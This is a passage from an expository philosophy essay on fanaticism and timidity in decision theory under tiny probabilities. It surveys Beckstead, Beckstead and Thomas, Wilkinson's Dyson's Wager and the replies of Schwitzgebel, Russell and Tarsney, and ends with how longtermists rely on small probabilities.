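Beckstead has no solution to this, so he asks what we should do until somebody finds one. We could fall back on intuition, but he points out that our intuitions produced the paradox. We could choose one theory and apply it everywhere, but every theory he knows of, including common sense, seems "buggy" in some cases. He compares moral theories to software, which is most likely to go wrong when people use it for something new, give it extreme inputs or have patched it without understanding the original fault. Infinite value is new and extreme, and a limit on value looks like a patch.

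Beckstead advises using different theories in different cases. When all outcomes are finite, we should use what he calls the Basic Approach, which combines the assumptions behind his case for the far future with expected utility theory. We should assume that whatever is best for the far future is also best for infinite value. If that assumption seems wrong and we have to weigh infinite against finite considerations, we should be timid.

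He puts the boundary at infinity partly because he is deeply disturbed by fanaticism but not by recklessness. Infinite value also causes problems for expected utility theory. Its continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A fanatic has to reject this axiom when A is eternal happiness, B is the best life any mortal has lived and C is an ordinary life, because she prefers any chance of A, however small, to B.

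Beckstead knows that his advice is inconsistent. To see how, let *k* be a large enough finite number of years and consider three tickets, this time for years of flourishing civilisation:

- A one-in-a-trillion chance of *k* years is better than a million years for certain, according to the Basic Approach.
- A one-in-a-trillion chance of flourishing for ever is better than the same chance of *k* years, by the Sure-Thing Principle.
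- A million years for certain is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of flourishing for ever, on a timid approach with a low enough limit.

These are the steps of his proof with the conclusion reversed, and they form a non-transitive ranking. Beckstead claims only that we have nothing better at present, and that it can be rational to use inconsistent assumptions if we do so "tastefully". He doesn't claim that the ranking is true, and he expects that more rational versions of ourselves wouldn't use it.

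He defends this with examples from physics and mathematics. Physicists knew that Niels Bohr's model of the atom was inconsistent, but they used it for more than a decade because it explained and predicted more than its rivals. Between 1899 and 1903, mathematicians proved that Georg Cantor's set theory was inconsistent, but they kept using it until Ernst Zermelo found a replacement in 1908. In both cases, they took care not to draw absurd conclusions from the inconsistent theory, but nobody concluded that any consistent theory would be better.

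A standard objection to non-transitive rankings is that they turn people into money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can start with A, pay a little to swap it for C, pay again to swap C for B, and pay once more to get A back. Beckstead replies that people do have preferences like these but never seem to lose their money this way. When they see what is happening, they change their preferences or refuse to trade.

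### Does "tastefully" guide a choice?

To some extent it does. Whether to use the Basic Approach or a timid one depends on whether infinite value is at stake, and people can't change that just because they dislike the answer. Beckstead's advice also has definite results that many people won't like. If the devil's tickets were for years of civilisation, every prize would be finite, and the Basic Approach would recommend every trade. It would also favour the one-in-a-trillion extinction project over saving a hundred thousand lives. The advice therefore addresses fanaticism about infinite value but not recklessness.

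Beckstead's advice to be timid is vaguer, because it doesn't specify where to put the limit on utility. Suppose the utopia in Infinite Research vs. Utopia has a utility of 1, infinite value has a utility of *L*, and the research is sure to succeed if success is possible. The research then has an expected utility of 10⁻ᴺ × *L*, so our descendants should choose it if *L* is greater than 10ᴺ. Two groups could both follow Beckstead's advice but make opposite choices because they picked different limits. With any limit, they would eventually stop if repeated failures kept pushing the probability towards zero, but the limit would determine how much they spent before stopping.

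His reply about money pumps has a similar weakness. A person can avoid losing money by refusing to keep trading, but if all three tickets are on the counter and she can take only one, she will prefer one of the others to whichever she takes. She could instead be timid about the whole set whenever it includes an infinite prize, and so take the million years. But if the shopkeeper then removed the infinite ticket, which she didn't want anyway, she would switch to the one-in-a-trillion chance of *k* years.

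The comparison with physics is also less helpful than it looks. Physicists could test Bohr's model against experiments and learn where it failed. Beckstead says that moral philosophy has few such checks and that it is hard to know what the intended result is. We therefore have to rely on our sense of which results are plausible, which he argues in chapter 2 is especially unreliable about the far future.

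Beckstead lists existential risk, along with infinite value and extreme long shots, among the subjects on which nobody has properly tested our values. By that standard, the Basic Approach may already be unreliable in the kind of finite cases his thesis depends on. He trusts it there because he thinks its assumptions do better than their rivals. That is a reason to prefer those assumptions, but it doesn't show that the approach goes wrong only in infinite cases.

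### Schwitzgebel's optional tool

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, puts the boundary somewhere else and refuses to make it precise. Responding to Beckstead and Thomas's version of the three-way choice, he thinks it leaves out a fourth option, rejecting formal approaches to such decisions. He sees formal decision theory as a model that people may use when it helps, not as a test of whether they are rational. Like Beckstead, he points out that physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity although nobody has reconciled them.

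Beckstead still gives a rule for every kind of case, but Schwitzgebel thinks we can rationally ignore what the formal theory recommends below some vague level of improbability. He declines to set an exact threshold because that would bring back the problems of timidity. He also thinks we should discount the extreme long-term future in much the same way. If he is right about that, Beckstead avoids fanaticism but also loses much of his argument for shaping the far future.

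The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments that giving up formulas doesn't help. If a person is disposed to accept or refuse each of the devil's trades, her dispositions taken together will be timid, reckless or non-transitive, even if she can't write them down. Chappell thought Schwitzgebel should conclude that there is no answer to what we ought to do in such cases.

Schwitzgebel replied that he doesn't have to commit himself in advance. One response might be the most reasonable if the devil actually appeared, but Schwitzgebel can't know now which one. He isn't sure whether he even understands an offer of 10⁵⁰⁰ years of life, or whether the person at the end of it would still be him.

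Chappell is right that the three-way choice is about how we rank the options, however informally. Schwitzgebel can avoid that choice only by leaving some options unranked. That seems reasonable for offers nobody will ever receive, but it is harder to defend for a donor who must choose this year between saving lives for certain and paying for a very small reduction in the risk of extinction. She understands both options well enough, and even if she refuses to rank them, her money will go to one of them or stay in the bank.

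## A life saved or a tiny chance of far more: Beckstead and Thomas, Wilkinson and their critics

Wilkinson imagines a donor choosing between two charities for her $2,000. One distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one more death with her money. The other studies positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. People might one day use it to run human minds that live blissful lives. The universe probably has the wrong structure for this, but there is a tiny chance that her donation would lead to infinitely many such lives. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first suggested computing with positronium.

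Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still do so if the bednets saved a billion people. If every good life adds the same amount of value, a large enough finite number of lives is sufficient for this result. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but he argues that the research is still the better option and that people who reject expected value theory have good reason to agree.

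One of his arguments comes from chapter 6 of Beckstead's dissertation, which Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas had by then turned into a paper.

### From chapter to article

Beckstead wrote the first draft, and Thomas contributed most of the revisions and new ideas. They keep the devil's offers, the three-way choice, the proof that reckless people are fanatics about infinite value, and the argument from moral uncertainty.

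Eliezer Yudkowsky described an earlier version of the devil's offer in a 2009 blog post, *The Lifespan Dilemma*. Someone has an 80% chance of living for 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ years. A powerful being offers her an astronomically longer life if she gives up one millionth of that chance, then keeps repeating the offer. Beckstead and Thomas turn this kind of puzzle into a general result about every theory that ranks prospects.

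To do so they need more exact definitions than the dissertation's, which leave open how small a slight increase in risk must be. In their 2020 working paper, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, for every percentage, however small, there is some payoff and some probability of getting it such that no larger finite payoff makes up for lowering the probability by that percentage. The journal version replaces the percentage with any standard for when two probabilities are close together. This deals with the worry that the devil's steps might shrink so fast that he approaches a chance of one half, say, without ever passing it. Any such standard must count some probabilities on both sides of one half as close to it, so he can step to one half and then below it.

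Recklessness, as Beckstead and Thomas now define it, is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.

They also give new arguments against timidity. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person would not swap it for a 9.9% chance of saving more lives, however many more. We can reach that swap in small steps. First we raise the prize to 10,000 lives, but add a 1% risk that a winning ticket saves only 999, the consolation prize. Then we raise the main prize to 100,000 and lower the consolation prize to 998. Each step makes the main prize ten times larger, but saves one fewer life in an event with a probability of one in a thousand. After 1,000 steps the consolation prize is nothing, and she has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this final ticket is better than the one she would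 not give up.

Another argument concerns a distant galaxy that we can't affect, where *n* good lives will exist with probability *p*. We can try to create *N* lives here, which will succeed only if those distant lives exist, or *n* lives here, which will succeed only in some other, much less likely event. *N* is a trillion times *n*, and the first option is a trillion times more likely to succeed, so it seems obviously better. But if we count lives everywhere, the first option gives a chance *p* of *n* + *N* lives, and the second gives a very slightly higher chance of *n* lives. In some cases like this, a timid theory implies that the first option is not better.

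One might try to avoid recklessness without limiting value by being averse to risk or by ignoring tiny probabilities. Risk aversion is not enough on the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, the best-defended alternative to expected utility theory. For a risk-averse person, the theory gives extra weight to a prospect's worse outcomes. A small chance of a payoff then counts for less, but it still counts for something, so a large enough payoff makes up for the difference unless utility has an upper limit.

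Ignoring every outcome below some threshold of probability fails for a different reason. A fair chance of ten more happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the best and worst tails of a prospect, except to break ties. This "tail discounting" gives sensible results for coin flips but not for probabilities close to the threshold. It implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

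Someone who accepts a limit on value may still favor some odd long shots. In one of their cases, the historians of a utopia are almost certain that its past was wonderful. If they are right, the world is already so close to the limit that a modest benefit to everyone alive would add almost nothing. A timid person may therefore prefer an option that benefits only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past.

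### Recklessness against dominance

The most important addition counts against the reckless, and it does not assume expected utility theory. It uses two principles:

- If A is sure to turn out at least as well as B, then A is at least as good as B.
- If A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B.

Suppose someone values every happy year equally and prefers a 1/2 chance of 3 years to 1 year for certain, a 1/4 chance of 13 years to 3 years for certain, and a 1/8 chance of 105 years to 13 years for certain. Any reckless person can continue a series like this for ever, because there is always a large enough next payoff for them to prefer. A single gamble can combine all these chances, paying 3 years with probability 1/2, 13 years with probability 1/4, 105 years with probability 1/8, and so on.

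1. The gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of 13 years and nothing otherwise, because it pays the same 13 years and also pays in every other case.
2. A 1/4 chance of 13 years is better than 3 years for certain, so the gamble is better than 3 years. The same reasoning shows that it is better than 13 years, 105 years and every other outcome it could have.
3. By the second principle, the gamble is better than itself.

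A reckless person who accepts transitivity must therefore reject one of the two principles. She will probably keep the first, which Beckstead and Thomas find even more compelling than the second. If so, she is still a fanatic about infinite value, because the proof of that needs only the first principle. The gamble is a general version of the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle in which a bet has an infinite expected payoff. The timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine avoid the problem.

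Beckstead and Thomas keep little of the practical advice in Beckstead's dissertation. They still think that helping our descendants flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But they add the worry that fanatics, to whom only the chance of infinite value matters, might be paralysed because they cannot judge how their actions affect it. They drop the advice to use different theories in different cases, and the comparison between moral theories and Bohr's atom. They leave the paradox unsolved, though they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

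### Wilkinson's four arguments

Wilkinson solves the paradox by accepting fanaticism about finite value, the view that any guaranteed finite good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough finite good.

Wilkinson first questions the intuition against fanaticism. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If we treat 1% as zero, we may well be wrong about far smaller probabilities too. This weakens the case against fanaticism but gives no positive reason to accept it.

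The argument from small trade-offs applies the devil's series of offers to saving lives. Its premise is that, for some fixed number *r* below 1, a large enough increase in a payoff always makes up for multiplying its probability by *r*. If *r* is .999999, about 230 million steps lead from saving one person for certain to a chance below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of saving a vast number. Wilkinson concedes that his opponents may reject the premise and consider doing so only a minor drawback.

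His next argument makes fanaticism harder to reject. It uses Scale Independence, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply all the values in both by the same positive number. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism thinks that no prize, however large, would make a one-in-a-billion chance better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Does she think the same about smaller benefits?

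- She may think that a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize is better than saving one life. If we multiply everything by 1,000, Scale Independence implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize 1,000 times as large is better than saving 1,000 lives. She has denied this, so she must reject Scale Independence.
- She may think that no such chance is better than any certain benefit, however small. Then, if she keeps Scale Independence, there must be a sharp break somewhere between one in a billion and certainty. However finely we divide that range, there will be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than any payoff at the higher one. Otherwise we could lead her down from certainty one step at a time. So she could not prefer a chance of saving billions of people to a very slightly higher chance of curing one headache.

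A limit on utility violates Scale Independence, and tail discounting produces the sharp break. A defender of limited utility may reply that multiplying everything by 1,000 is a real change, because saving 1,000 people is not the same as saving one. Wilkinson answers that a theory which adds up value has no natural unit or zero point, and determines only how differences in value compare. So anyone who ranks prospects differently at different scales must rely on something about value that their own theory leaves out.

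The last two arguments concern events that nobody can change. If average well-being is what matters, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which critics consider absurd. Avoiding a similar dependence when choosing between prospects requires at least Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known outcome to two prospects never changes their ranking. Someone who rejects this principle may have to research ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support.

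Wilkinson shows that the choices of someone who accepts it but rejects fanaticism can still depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. His argument uses Stochastic Dominance, which even most critics of expected utility theory accept. Under this principle, one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

Suppose that, however large *V* is, the donor doesn't think a one-in-a-million chance of saving *V* lives is better than saving one life for certain. She is also very uncertain how much value Egyptian history contained, and so how much value the world contains in total. Saving one life takes the total past a given level only if the total would otherwise fall less than one life short, which is extremely unlikely if her uncertainty covers a wide enough range. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of taking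 the total past that level from almost any distance below it.

With the right kind of uncertainty, the long shot is therefore more likely to reach every level, so it is better by Stochastic Dominance. A Cauchy distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, is suitable if its middle half extends at least a million lives either side of the centre. The donor must then prefer the long shot because she is uncertain about Egypt, although she would not prefer it if she knew what had happened there.

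She may know enough about Egypt to rule out such extreme possibilities. But Wilkinson also cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the right shape. If Tarsney is right, Stochastic Dominance alone will often favour long shots with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably those with much smaller chances. People who reject fanaticism would then have to accept many of the bets they hoped to avoid.

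In the Indology objection, Wilkinson makes the donor uncertain instead about the Indus Valley civilisation (about 3300 to 1300 BCE), which archaeologists know less well. Suppose that years of research could establish exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the donor discovered, Background Independence would lead her to conclude that the long shot is no better than saving one life. She knows this in advance, yet until she does the research, she must judge the long shot better.

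Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism, so he accepts fanaticism and recommends the positronium research. Beckstead sees fanaticism as a sign that a theory has broken down, and works around it. They are closer on finite payoffs, because Beckstead's Basic Approach also favours finite long shots. They disagree about infinite payoffs. Beckstead's advice implies that a donor who really faced Dyson's Wager should be timid and buy the bednets.

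### Russell's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the distant-galaxy argument and the Indology objection. He finds that, given some modest assumptions, the general principles that make these arguments attractive are inconsistent with fanaticism.

The distant-galaxy argument appeals to Separability, the idea that adding the same background prospect to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is uncertain. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters. We toss a coin until it lands heads. Prospect W yields 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Prospects X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in each case: 1, 3, 7, and so on. Stochastic Dominance implies that W is better than both X and Y. Separability then implies that a copy of W here and another in a distant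 galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

Russell then uses one extra coin to decide how to pair the outcomes of X and Y. Each cell below lists the number of lives if the first heads in the main series comes on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on.

| Prospect | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
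| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |
| Two copies of W | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

X and Y together always yield exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so they cannot be worse. If only the number of lives matters, Separability and Stochastic Dominance cannot both be true.

Beckstead and Thomas had already written that they might tolerate modest violations of Separability and were worried only by dramatic ones. Russell replies that if the general principle is false, we should also trust our intuitions about particular cases less. He finds that restricting Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction. This restricted version still implies fanaticism when combined with Stochastic Dominance and the assumption that gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. But it is hard to see why distant galaxies should be irrelevant only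 when the number of possible outcomes is finite, and Russell leaves that question open.

Wilkinson's Indology objection is weaker. It relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if A would not be better than B given any possible answer to some question, then A is not better than B before we know the answer. Fanatics violate this principle too. Suppose A and B are independent gambles of the St Petersburg kind, each better than any of its own possible outcomes, and A's payoffs are slightly larger than B's. By Stochastic Dominance, A is better than B. But every payoff of A is finite, and we can choose the gambles so that B is better than any of them. So the fanatic can also predict with certainty that she would change her mind and prefer B once she learned how A turned out.

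Here too, Russell finds a weaker principle that fanatics can keep. He calls it the Sure Thing Principle, a name Beckstead gave to a different principle. Under Russell's principle, if two prospects are equally good supposing some event doesn't happen, their overall ranking must match their ranking supposing it does. Combined with Stochastic Dominance, Background Independence and some further assumptions, this implies fanaticism about either gains or losses. A fanatic about losses would accept any certain finite loss to avoid a tiny chance of some much larger one. This is weaker than Wilkinson's conclusion, because someone could be a fanatic about losses and still buy the bednets.

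Opponents of fanaticism can keep some of the unrestricted principles. For example, a theory can set separate limits on the value of nearby events and the value of distant events, then add the two values. This theory satisfies Separability and Negative Reflection and is not fanatical. Its drawback is that the value in a distant galaxy can get so close to its limit that no further improvement there would make up for a great loss here. Russell thinks that every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. I think his reply removes Wilkinson's best reason for calling fanaticism the lesser absurdity, but it doesn't affect the dilemma about scale.

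Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that the opposing intuitions are also unstable because, in their full generality, they conflict with three plausible principles: rankings never run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and for any outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. This conflict can support an argument for a weak form of fanaticism, but only with more contentious premises. Tarsney prefers a middle position that allows a person to leave the long shot and the sure thing unranked.

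Other philosophers have continued to defend the ordinary reaction. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* supports a moderate decision theory on which funding speculative research like the positronium project is not the better choice. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) replied to Wilkinson's paper in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, which also appeared in *Ethics*.

### The probabilities longtermists rely on

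Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill discuss the fanaticism objection in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper that became a chapter of the book *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They consider it one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They think nobody can settle the matter yet, because research on non-fanatical decision theories has barely begun, but that early results suggest the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism may be too great.

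They also doubt that their argument needs extreme probabilities, at least when a whole society is deciding. The risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is roughly one in a million, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence, ten times the risk of death on that drive. Other arguments for reducing existential risk rely on far smaller numbers. Russell quotes an estimate by Bostrom which implies that lowering the risk by one in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 lives.

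Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the case is less clear for individuals. If $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance and each dollar adds equally to it, a donor who gives $10,000 buys a chance of one in ten billion. Someone who ignores probabilities that small could support the billion-dollar programme and still see no point in contributing to it, even if such contributions fund the whole programme.

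Wilkinson offers a possible answer in his reply to the philosopher Bradley Monton. Monton argues that a person lives only once, and for too short a time for her long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so it may be a good policy for all of them to maximise expected value. This is a reasonable reply for the donor with a one-in-ten-billion chance. For a donor with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, it helps only if the universe contains vastly more donors than the Earth ever will, though Wilkinson thinks it plausible that there are infinitely many.
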